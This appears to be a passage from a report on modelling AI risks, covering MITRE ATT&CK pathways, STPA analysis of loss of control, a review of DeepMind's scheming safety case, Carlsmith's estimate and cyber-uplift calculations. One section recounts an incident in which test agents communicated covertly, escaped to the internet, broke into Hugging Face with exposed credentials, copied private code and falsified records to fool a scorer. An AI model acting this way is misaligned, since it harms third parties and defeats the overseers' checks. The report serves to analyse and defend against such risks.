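The four steps of the fraud came from common sense. For more complicated attacks, analysts can use an existing list of stages. The best known is MITRE's ATT&CK, which separates tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve) from techniques (how the attacker does it). When Murray and colleagues used it in 2025 for their cyber study, it had 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact.

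They had considered building attack trees, a computer security counterpart to fault trees, for typical networks, but decided against it because a single network cannot represent a whole class of victims, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts might have had to estimate too many values. They also preferred ATT&CK to the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, because ATT&CK's larger set of tactics can describe both a simple attack by a hobbyist and a long operation by a state.

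ATT&CK is a vocabulary, however, and analysts have to turn it into a pathway themselves. Attackers can use the tactics in different orders, repeat some and leave out others. Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would cause the whole attack to fail. They ask experts for one probability for each tactic, covering every use of it during the attack, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every included tactic. This keeps the model small, but it ignores partial success and tactics that improve the attacker's chances without being essential.

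An analyst can also count the same failure twice. In some of their models, Murray and colleagues treat reconnaissance as certain to succeed, because an attacker who fails at it never starts the attack, so the failure already reduces the number of attempts. Likewise, in the fraud example, an analyst can count 1,000 attempts and give the choice of a victim a probability of 0.50, or count only the 500 attempts that have a victim and drop that step. Both give 10 successful frauds. Counting 500 attempts and keeping the step wrongly gives 5.

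Analysts of CBRN risks, manipulation and loss of control have no equally established catalogue of stages. Murray and colleagues intend their method to work for all of these domains, but they have tested it extensively only on cyber offence. Without a shared list, each developer must define its own stages, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether one has missed a step that another included. For loss of control, a list of an attacker's objectives would also be the wrong starting point. Methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are designed for accidents without an attacker.

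### How finely to split a pathway

An analyst could divide any of the fraud's four steps further. Obtaining a transfer, for example, might require the employee to agree (0.50), the company's own checks to miss the problem (0.40) and the bank to let the payment through (0.50). The product is still 0.10, but the smaller steps may be easier to estimate. A bank may have figures on how many suspicious payments it stops, even if nobody has figures for the whole step. The split also shows that the fraud is least likely to get past the company's checks, and so a call-back rule would help most there.

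Murray and colleagues identify further advantages. Experts can estimate a narrow step more easily because they have fewer things to consider at once. Benchmarks usually test narrow skills, so they match narrow steps better. A detailed model also shows which uncertain number most affects the result, and therefore where more research would be most useful.

The main drawback is that the analyst has to list the routes and will miss some. An expert asked how often criminals gain an employee's trust may draw on experience of every method criminals use, but the OR gate includes only messages and calls. If there were a third, independent route with a probability of 0.10, the chance of gaining trust would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.46, and the model's estimate of 0.40 would be too low.

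Experts may also have different events in mind. One might estimate how often an employee agrees to pay a small invoice, while another estimates how often a bank lets a large payment through. Multiplying their answers gives a figure for a fraud that neither was considering. An expert who estimates the transfer step as a whole avoids this problem.

Long chains can also magnify a consistent bias. If an expert underestimates the probability of each of 10 steps by 10%, the product of the estimates is about 35% of the correct value. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel, but an analyst should not rely on this when the same person has estimated every step.

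Finally, detailed models take a lot of expert time. Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete a single model with Murray and colleagues' method, because they must estimate most of the values for several levels of AI capability.

Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting steps until an expert can estimate each one and the model covers every separate way AI might help. They leave out steps an attacker doesn't need and steps whose failure the model already counts elsewhere. They also avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. They don't split a step if data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. In their cyber study, they add that attacks by states are often better left at the level of tactics, because the methods are unknown or vary too much.

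Under these rules, a model has more detail where a step is difficult for the attacker and AI could make it easier. In the fraud case, that means dividing the transfer into smaller steps and probably keeping the choice of a victim as a single step. Modelling every step in equal detail would put much of the extra work into steps that hardly affect the result.

### Building a biological threat model

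Analysts can model the threat from biological weapons without an equivalent of ATT&CK. Chin starts with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN risks, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. These capabilities can also support medical research, so much of the threat model covers what would have to happen between the hazard and the release.

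The Code names the stages. The European Commission text on CBRN risks lists the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons or materials. The list doesn't set a fixed sequence, so the analyst has to decide how the stages fit together. An actor might design and develop a weapon or acquire an existing one, so these routes are alternative inputs to an OR gate. Both routes require release, so it belongs to every minimal cut set.

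The analyst also has to specify the actor, because the same stage can be easy for one actor and almost impossible for another. A state programme already employs specialists, so it may gain little from an AI model that explains standard biology. A person without training might gain much more from the explanation but still fail at the practical work. Murray and colleagues describe estimates by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti that specify the actor. They consider how the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would change if AI enabled more science and engineering undergraduates to produce a dangerous pathogen. Because the estimates specify an actor, a stage and a harm, the analyst can see where evidence about undergraduates' laboratory skills fits in the risk model.

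For each stage, the analyst then asks whether the actor could fail, whether the AI model would change the likelihood of failure, and who could intervene. A provider can restrict what its model explains, while suppliers and public authorities can better control access to materials. As in the fraud case, the strongest safeguard may be outside the provider's control.

Analysts can roughly check these estimates against history. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. If the stage estimates for a world without AI imply an attack every year, at least one of them is too high. The check is much weaker for a world with AI, because the historical record provides little evidence about attackers whom a new model might enable.

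The Code's entry also covers accidents, so the tree needs a branch in which somebody releases an agent unintentionally. That branch has no adversary, so describing actors, targets and vectors does little to help the analyst trace it.

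## Pathways without a human attacker: accidents and loss of control

An analyst modeling fraud or sabotage can start with the perpetrator's goals. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and when people lose control of an AI system, the system itself may be the only actor to profile. The analyst therefore has to work from the model's capabilities and propensities, and propensities vary with training and task in ways that are still hard to predict.

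Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study AI that a developer uses internally. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt what the AI does in time to prevent serious harm. This is close to the Code's definition but adds the time limit. They decided against estimating the risk as a chain of probabilities because there is no accepted list of stages, tests of propensity are too immature to supply the numbers, and no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no historical rate to start from.

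A short record with no events is weak evidence that the risk is low. If something has not happened in *T* years, the usual 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/*T*. Three years of capable AI agents without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only rates above about one a year, and applying even that limit to next year assumes that next year's agents will behave like this year's.

The hazard may also respond to the safeguard. Unlike a valve under inspection, a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful actions in trials. Analysts can use 10% as the miss rate in real use only if the model acts the same way there and does not adapt to the monitor.

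### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a handbook in 2018, does not need an attacker. Fault trees usually trace harm back to events such as a broken part. An analyst using STPA treats safety as a problem of control and looks for instructions that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if every part works. The analysis has four steps:

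1. Define the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system and its hazards. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions by asking, for each instruction, when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would create a hazard.
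4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, for example because a controller has a false picture of the system.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent change the software behind its online service. A second program, the monitor, reads the agent's logs and sends warnings to a developer, who can stop the agent. The loss is a long outage for customers, and the hazard is a harmful change in the live software. The table shows how a single control action, stopping the agent, could be unsafe.

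| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The developer lets the agent continue while it makes a harmful change |
| Given when it should not be | The developer stops the agent halfway through a repair and leaves the software broken |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The developer stops the agent after the harmful change has gone live |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The developer restarts the agent before anybody has found the cause |

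*From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a full description: the controller, the control action, the type of error, the context and the hazard. In the late stop, the developer (controller) stops the agent (control action) too late (type of error), when the change is already live (context), so customers are using faulty software (hazard).

This could happen even if the monitor flags the right change, the manager approves the stop within the normal time and the developer carries it out correctly. In a hypothetical case, a harmful change goes live 12 minutes after the agent starts on it. The monitor reads the logs every 30 minutes, so the evidence waits 15 minutes on average. The developer then needs a manager's approval, which takes another 15 minutes. The stop comes about 30 minutes after the agent starts, when the change has been live for 18 minutes.

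With the approval rule, the stop cannot arrive in time, because approval alone takes longer than 12 minutes. Without the rule, it arrives in time only if the monitor reads the logs within those 12 minutes, which happens 40% of the time. A more accurate monitor would not improve the odds in either case. The company would do better to read the logs every 5 minutes and let the developer act alone, or to hold every change for 45 minutes before it goes live, although the delay would also slow down useful work.

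*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop is operating properly. An analyst could add "the stop arrives too late" to a fault tree, but would have to think of it first. In STPA, checking whether a control action comes too late is a routine step. STPA does not supply probabilities, so the analyst still needs another way to decide which of many unsafe actions matter most.

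### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They reconstructed the case from public documents and assumed the company already had reasonable safeguards, including logging, human review and restricted environments for at least some agents. In their control structure, an oversight team supervises the engineer and the agent, and the agent changes the code. They defined six losses and eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match what the model can do.

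Carlucci and colleagues highlight one unsafe control action in which the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has already produced harmful output. They trace this to slow decision procedures and to warnings that sit in a queue or get lost. Such a delay is realistic, since they report that both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has ended.

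They added two related methods. They used one to check whether published safety frameworks describe a complete system of control, and found a named role with authority to expand a model's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. The frameworks also did not specify who may pause a model. Each company may well have someone with that authority, but outsiders cannot check. A company that has to work out who is in charge during an emergency will stop its agent later than one that already knows.

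They used the other method to look at how ordinary work can weaken sound safeguards. For example, when an agent submits code with an explanation, a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, and busy staff remove alarms that have never caught anything. Because the same pressures act on every safeguard, several layers can weaken together. A new model can also weaken them overnight if the monitors are still set up for the old one.

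These are hypotheses about how a company could lose control. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm them, so they also declined to rank the hazards. They used a language model to propose loss scenarios, which may have affected what they considered. The method for studying ordinary work is also limited by its assumption that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

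An earlier study, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), applied STPA to a published threat model and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. A stronger test would have several teams analyse the same system using different methods, then compare the causes they identify.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. Its tests indicated that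 Gemini did not meet these conditions.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and drew up their own pathways to harm to compare with the company's. They distinguish precursor pathways, which weaken a developer's defences, from harm-materialisation pathways, which lead directly to severe harm. Each kind can start with a misaligned model or with ordinary human failings.

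| | Misaligned model | Human error or over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | The model weakens safety systems in the course of its routine work | Staff delegate more and more until they no longer understand the work |
| Harm-materialisation | The model causes severe harm by its own deliberate actions | An employee gives the model too much access or a badly specified task |

A precursor may do no visible damage for months, but it makes a later failure more likely and more severe, perhaps one involving a different model. An analyst who assesses each model separately could miss the connection.

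The pathways in the right-hand column don't require stealth or scheming. In one of the reviewers' examples, an engineer uses a coding agent on a system close to live services. The agent changes some settings, the automatic checks pass and a colleague approves. The new settings then cause a chain of failures under normal variations in traffic, taking down cloud services for hospitals, airlines and payment companies. This could happen even if DeepMind's tests are entirely accurate about Gemini's lack of stealth.

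Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents in conventional software to show that ordinary unreliability can cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Their threshold for severe harm is $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so only CrowdStrike qualifies on the financial measure. That one case is enough to counter DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so.

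The reviewers found other gaps in the threat model. DeepMind described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) but did not rate their probability or severity in a structured way. It was unclear whether the case covered mistakes, or human misuse of a model that was also scheming. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, but an agent in use also has memory, tools and instructions, which can provide information and access that the model would otherwise have to obtain. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

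Some of this criticism concerns the wording, because the headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, while the text dealt only with scheming. DeepMind had itself named several weaknesses, including that AI agents may act faster than humans can supervise them. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had informed a decision to deploy the model or was done as research. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the relevant abilities on the tasks DeepMind set, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

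### Carlsmith's six stages

Despite these difficulties, some researchers have estimated the probability of loss of control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that can make plans and understand what they would gain by carrying them out. He breaks the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

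| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
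| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The best-known objection to this kind of calculation is that multiplying many stages biases the answer downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, and consistent underestimates compound, as they do in a long attack chain. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. At the fifth stage, for example, the forecaster should picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and developers have failed to prevent it. A single chain also leaves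 out other routes to the same outcome.

Carlsmith accepts that the multi-stage structure can distort an estimate, but defends it on the grounds that separate premises show where people disagree. He offers the total as a rough judgement to compare with other ways of thinking about the question. One such comparison groups some of the stages. His figures for the third, fourth and fifth imply a combined probability of 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 10%. A forecaster who accepts each figure but thinks 10% is far too low for the three together has to revise either the separate figures or the combined one. The same check can also reveal a total that is too high because the forecaster overestimated every stage.

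### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

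The sources of risk included several of the kinds listed in the Code. The agents had the capability to find and exploit software flaws, which the test, ExploitGym, was measuring. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research prototype, to be persistent and to work with other agents. As for affordances, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and the agents could reach an internal store of software packages. The test was also a source of risk because it gave many agents an impossible task. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require.

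The chain began in May, well before the attack, when agents in training started to leave one another messages in the package store, and some reached the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, repaired the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July.

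On 8 July agents found a new way to exchange messages and reached the internet again. Two days later they found working Hugging Face credentials that others had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands inside Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of them and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. After a further alert, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

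According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI writes that the agents expected to find material and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many agents believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents tried falsifying records on a small scale. This is direct evidence that a system being tested can respond to the way it is checked as well as to the task.

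Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is the better supported one because they saw around 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. However, they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of the missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI's own report.

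Three of the four types of unsafe control action appear in that account. OpenAI did not stop the test in June, ended its pause in July before it had closed every route out, and gave the final stop too late. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, because different agents carried it out in later runs. But the leaders responsible for incident response, who were the controller in STPA terms, did not know about the message board or grasp its significance in early July, although another team had seen agents using one in May.

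The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. To turn that count into a rate, analysts would need to know how many runs could have produced such an incident.

### What earlier threat models had named

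In their reviews, Barrett and colleagues (April 2026) and Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) had between them anticipated much of the chain.

| Link in the incident | How far the two studies had named it |
|---|---|
| A test environment with a faulty boundary | Fully: Barrett and colleagues work through a badly configured test environment as a route to severe harm |
| A warning that does not lead to a timely stop | Fully: both studies describe delays in responding |
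| Agents that combine their access | Partly: Barrett and colleagues raise it as a subject for further study, outside their main pathways |
| Unwanted behaviour acquired in training | Partly: Barrett and colleagues mention the danger in general terms |
| Impossible tasks that lead agents to cheat | Barely: the nearest warning concerns badly specified tasks |
| An attack on another company to learn how a test is scored | Not as a motive, although attacks on outside targets appear |

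DeepMind's threat model would have been less useful. Its three threats all involve sabotage, while these agents were trying to pass a test. They also got far without exceptional stealth, continuing after they set off alerts in June and early July. They did have situational awareness, the other ability DeepMind had tested for, since they reasoned about the scorer and the records of their own actions. The incident does not disprove DeepMind's claim, because the damage was probably well below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

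The links that nobody had described in detail were why the agents acted and how they helped one another. An analyst working through a list of attackers would not have found them, and the published STPA study models a single coding agent, so its diagram has no channel between agents. The next analysis can easily fill both gaps by drawing every resource that agents share as a possible communication channel and asking what an agent is likely to do when its task cannot be done.

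## Baseline risk and uplift: calculating what an AI system adds

Criminals defrauded companies and broke into computers long before they had language models. To find out what an AI system adds, an analyst therefore needs to estimate both the baseline risk, when nobody uses the system, and the risk when criminals do use it. The difference is the marginal risk. Loss of control has no baseline, as Murray and colleagues note. Without a capable AI system there is nothing to lose control of, so the whole risk is new.

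### The risk equation

Murray and colleagues calculate a risk by multiplying three quantities: how often a harmful chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm it then causes. For misuse they split the first into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI could both tempt more people to attack and let each of them work faster. This gives four factors:

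Expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The payment fraud can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. This time the companies have laxer payment checks, so half of the employees who trust the criminals go on to make a transfer. Without AI, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05. If 100 groups each make two attempts a year and a success costs the victim $1m, the baseline is:

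100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1m = $10m a year

Now the groups get an AI system. It raises their chance of finding a suitable victim from 0.50 to 0.60, of gaining trust from 0.40 to 0.50 and of obtaining a transfer from 0.50 to 0.60, but doesn't help them cash out. The probability of success becomes 0.09. The system also attracts 20 new groups, saves each group enough time for a third attempt and increases the average loss by 10%:

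120 × 3 × 0.09 × $1.1m ≈ $35.6m a year

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the increase (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 46% |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1.1m | 1.1 | 7% |
| Damage per year | $10m | $35.6m | 3.56 | |

The damage more than triples, although no single factor doubles. Adding the four increases (20%, 50%, 80% and 10%) would give only $26m. An analyst who tested only whether AI makes frauds more successful would estimate $18m, about half the correct figure.

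The last column follows a method from Murray and colleagues' cyber study. When factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the share due to extra attempts is log 1.5 divided by log 3.56, or 32%.

The example assumes that the victims do not improve their defences. If the banks also used AI and cut the chance of a transfer from 0.60 to 0.30, the damage would be $17.8m. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) therefore examines how AI helps both defenders and attackers before predicting which side will gain more. The cyber study leaves out improved defences because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, so its figures are best read as the risk if defences stay the same.

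### Success, volume, targets and new attacks

Murray and colleagues call an increase in the probability of success "efficacy uplift" and an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift". In the fraud case, efficacy uplift is 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8, and volume uplift is (120 × 3) / (100 × 2), also 1.8. The two are equally harmful here, but volume uplift gives a company's security staff more work even if they stop every attack. Efficacy uplift means that their existing checks stop a smaller proportion of attacks.

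Target uplift means that attackers can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, because a change of target can raise some factors and lower others. For example, a group might stop attacking small companies, where it has a 0.09 chance of stealing $1.1m, and use AI to attack large ones, where it has a 0.03 chance of stealing $5m. The expected damage per attempt rises from $99,000 to $150,000, but the success rate falls by two-thirds, so anyone who measured only efficacy would wrongly conclude that AI had made the group less dangerous.

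Attacks that were impossible before AI have a baseline of zero, so no multiplier can describe the increase. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Because nobody does this today, the analyst has to justify absolute numbers of attackers and attempts without historical data. If AI let five groups a year each make one attempt at a new kind of fraud, with a 0.02 chance of causing $50m of damage, the analyst would add $5m to the total expected annual damage. Murray and colleagues believe that attacks nobody has yet thought of require a different method.

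### Nine models of cyberattacks

The most detailed published use of the equation is the study of nine cyberattack scenarios from December 2025. Its method has six steps:

1. Select the scenarios.
2. Build a model of each one from the four factors.
3. Estimate the baseline.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability, in this case two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
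6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

Human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, but the published results for all nine scenarios use estimates from a language model simulating several experts.

The baseline describes attackers who have no AI or gain almost nothing from it. Murray and colleagues took their data from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the trade press. Most of the statistics cover the preceding two or three years, before attackers widely adopted AI. The models of that period were also poor at hacking. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks.

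These data are limited. Attackers say little about their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and sources give very different values for the same quantity. A cybersecurity expert therefore reviewed each baseline. In one test of this safeguard, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, as well as the reasons given for those three, and the reviewer disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one set of estimates.

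They then calculated the risk at two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in October 2025, when the leading results were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was saturation, where an AI system can reliably solve all the tasks. At both levels they assumed that attackers had bypassed every safeguard. They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access, as the water utility example did with its "share past safeguards".

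In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected yearly loss. The increase relative to baseline was largest for fraud by hobbyists, and the simulated experts attributed this to AI's help with writing personal messages and researching targets. At saturation the estimates were significantly higher again. The simulated experts described a threshold for sabotage of a large infrastructure facility. They thought the AI of 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated intrusions, but that a system able to solve every task probably could.

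The two exceptions, where the estimates fell, were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Another was that an average can fall when the range of an estimate narrows, even if the best guess stays the same. For example, if a baseline allows for 1, 10 or 40 groups with equal probability, the average is 17. If the estimate with AI allows for 8, 10 or 12 with equal probability, the average is 10. The simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders expert attackers.

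The same effect lowered individual factors in some scenarios where the total rose, so those increases may be underestimated. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, they predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than 10 times as large.

No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts thought that more frequent attacks would require more infrastructure and attract more police attention.

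Murray and colleagues identify three stages of an attack where AI helped most: initial access (getting into the victim's systems), execution (running malicious code there) and impact (doing the damage, such as making files unusable). Their detailed results add lateral movement (moving from one machine to others) and privilege escalation (gaining greater control over a system). Initial access was among the most important stages in many scenarios, but in others its estimated probability of success fell.

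Evidence of target uplift was also mixed. AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies with ransomware but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. The number of attackers targeting infrastructure grew more for large facilities than for small ones, especially between the AI of 2025 and saturation. However, successful attacks on large facilities grew less.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can still help with comparisons, such as judging which defences to improve first. Even comparisons need care, because a difference between two scenarios may come from how widely the simulated experts set their ranges.

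### Ransomware against smaller companies

The study sets out one baseline in full, for criminal groups of about 10 people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, which they rent from a larger operator. They also steal data and threaten to publish it.

Murray and colleagues count the groups by starting from about 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups that rent such software. They assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They estimate that 40% of the 200 attack companies in this range, which leaves 80, and that 40% of the 80 both lock files and steal data, which leaves 32. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a flaw in the victim's software, so they apply this share to the 32 and get nine groups, which they round to 10.

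Nobody records how many attacks a group attempts. An estimate based on staff time gives 150 a year, one based on past successes gives 350, and one based on how often a group needs a ransom to stay motivated gives 400. Murray and colleagues choose 200, relying most on the staff-time estimate. This choice is a judgement, and a different number would change the result considerably. The estimate of 350 assumes that 10% of attacks succeed, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%, which would raise the estimate to about 550.

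That success rate comes from the ATT&CK framework. The model includes 11 of its 14 tactics, treats two of the 11 as certain to succeed and multiplies the probabilities of the other nine. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. To this Murray and colleagues add $165,000 for the ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. With the damage per success rounded to $0.8m, the baseline is:

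10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m ≈ $102m a year

They check this against the criminals' income. Each group would collect about $2.1m a year in ransoms. If every affiliate earned at the same rate, payments worldwide would total about $600m, compared with a reported $813m in 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated damage.

The next table shows how the estimates change with AI. The values outside the brackets are the most likely ones, except for the first total. The brackets give the 5th to 95th percentile range.

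| Quantity | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.30m–$1.50m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
| Total damage per year | $102m (simple product) | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The baseline of $102m a year and the figure of $103m for the AI of late 2025 are calculated differently, so the $1m gap between them doesn't measure what the AI adds. The $102m is a product of best guesses, whereas the $103m is the most likely value in a simulated distribution with a long tail of very large losses. The most likely value in such a distribution can be far below the average. If losses are $1m in nine years out of 10 and $91m in the tenth, the most likely loss is $1m and the average is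 $10m. Multiplying the most likely values for late 2025 in the same way as the baseline gives roughly $260m, about 2.5 times the baseline. This comparison is still crude, and Murray and colleagues use averages when they calculate uplift.

The two totals with AI come from the same kind of simulation, so comparing them is fairer. The most likely loss almost doubles between late 2025 and saturation. However, for late 2025 alone, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, so the direction of the change is much better supported than its size.

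AI does not improve every part of the attack. The simulated experts doubted that it would persuade more victims to pay, because payment depends mainly on the victim's finances, its insurance and whether it has backups the attackers cannot reach.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for the stages of an attack that used to demand the most. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. If AI did part of that work, other groups could carry out attacks that only well-funded groups can carry out now.

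Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and put together a set of typical attacks, which they compare to the basket of goods used to measure inflation. Within each attack they look for bottlenecks, which Murray and colleagues describe as steps that take at least 10% of the attacker's total resources. They then propose tests of how much AI reduces the resources those steps take. The tests compare the time AI needs with the time people or ordinary software need, and measure how reliably AI succeeds, how much expertise its user requires and whether it can repeat the step against many targets. Rodriguez and colleagues aim to combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model.

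In a first trial, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. This conclusion is about models from early 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Their criticism of existing tests may remain valid for longer. They found that evaluators focus on exploiting software flaws and neglect stages where AI also shows promise, such as gathering information, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system.

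The fraud example shows where the two approaches differ. Suppose an attempt takes a group 100 hours: 60 to choose a victim, 25 to gain trust, 10 to obtain the transfer and 5 to cash out. If AI cuts the first step to 10 hours, the group can make twice as many attempts in the same time. Each attempt is still as likely to succeed as before, so a test of success rates would show no uplift, but the yearly damage could double.

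Cashing out has the opposite problem. It takes only 5% of the group's time, so it does not count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule. But it fails half the time, so an AI system that made it always succeed would also double the damage.

When an AI system saves criminals time or money, the effect on harm depends on what they do with the savings. They might attack more often, choose harder targets or keep a larger profit. An analyst who uses the risk equation has to make an explicit assumption about this, although the data for it are poor. The savings are easier to measure in a test, and they can be an early sign of a change in criminals' behaviour, before it appears in any statistics. The two approaches work well together if the analyst uses the measured savings as evidence for the numbers of actors and attempts.

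### Choosing the reference point

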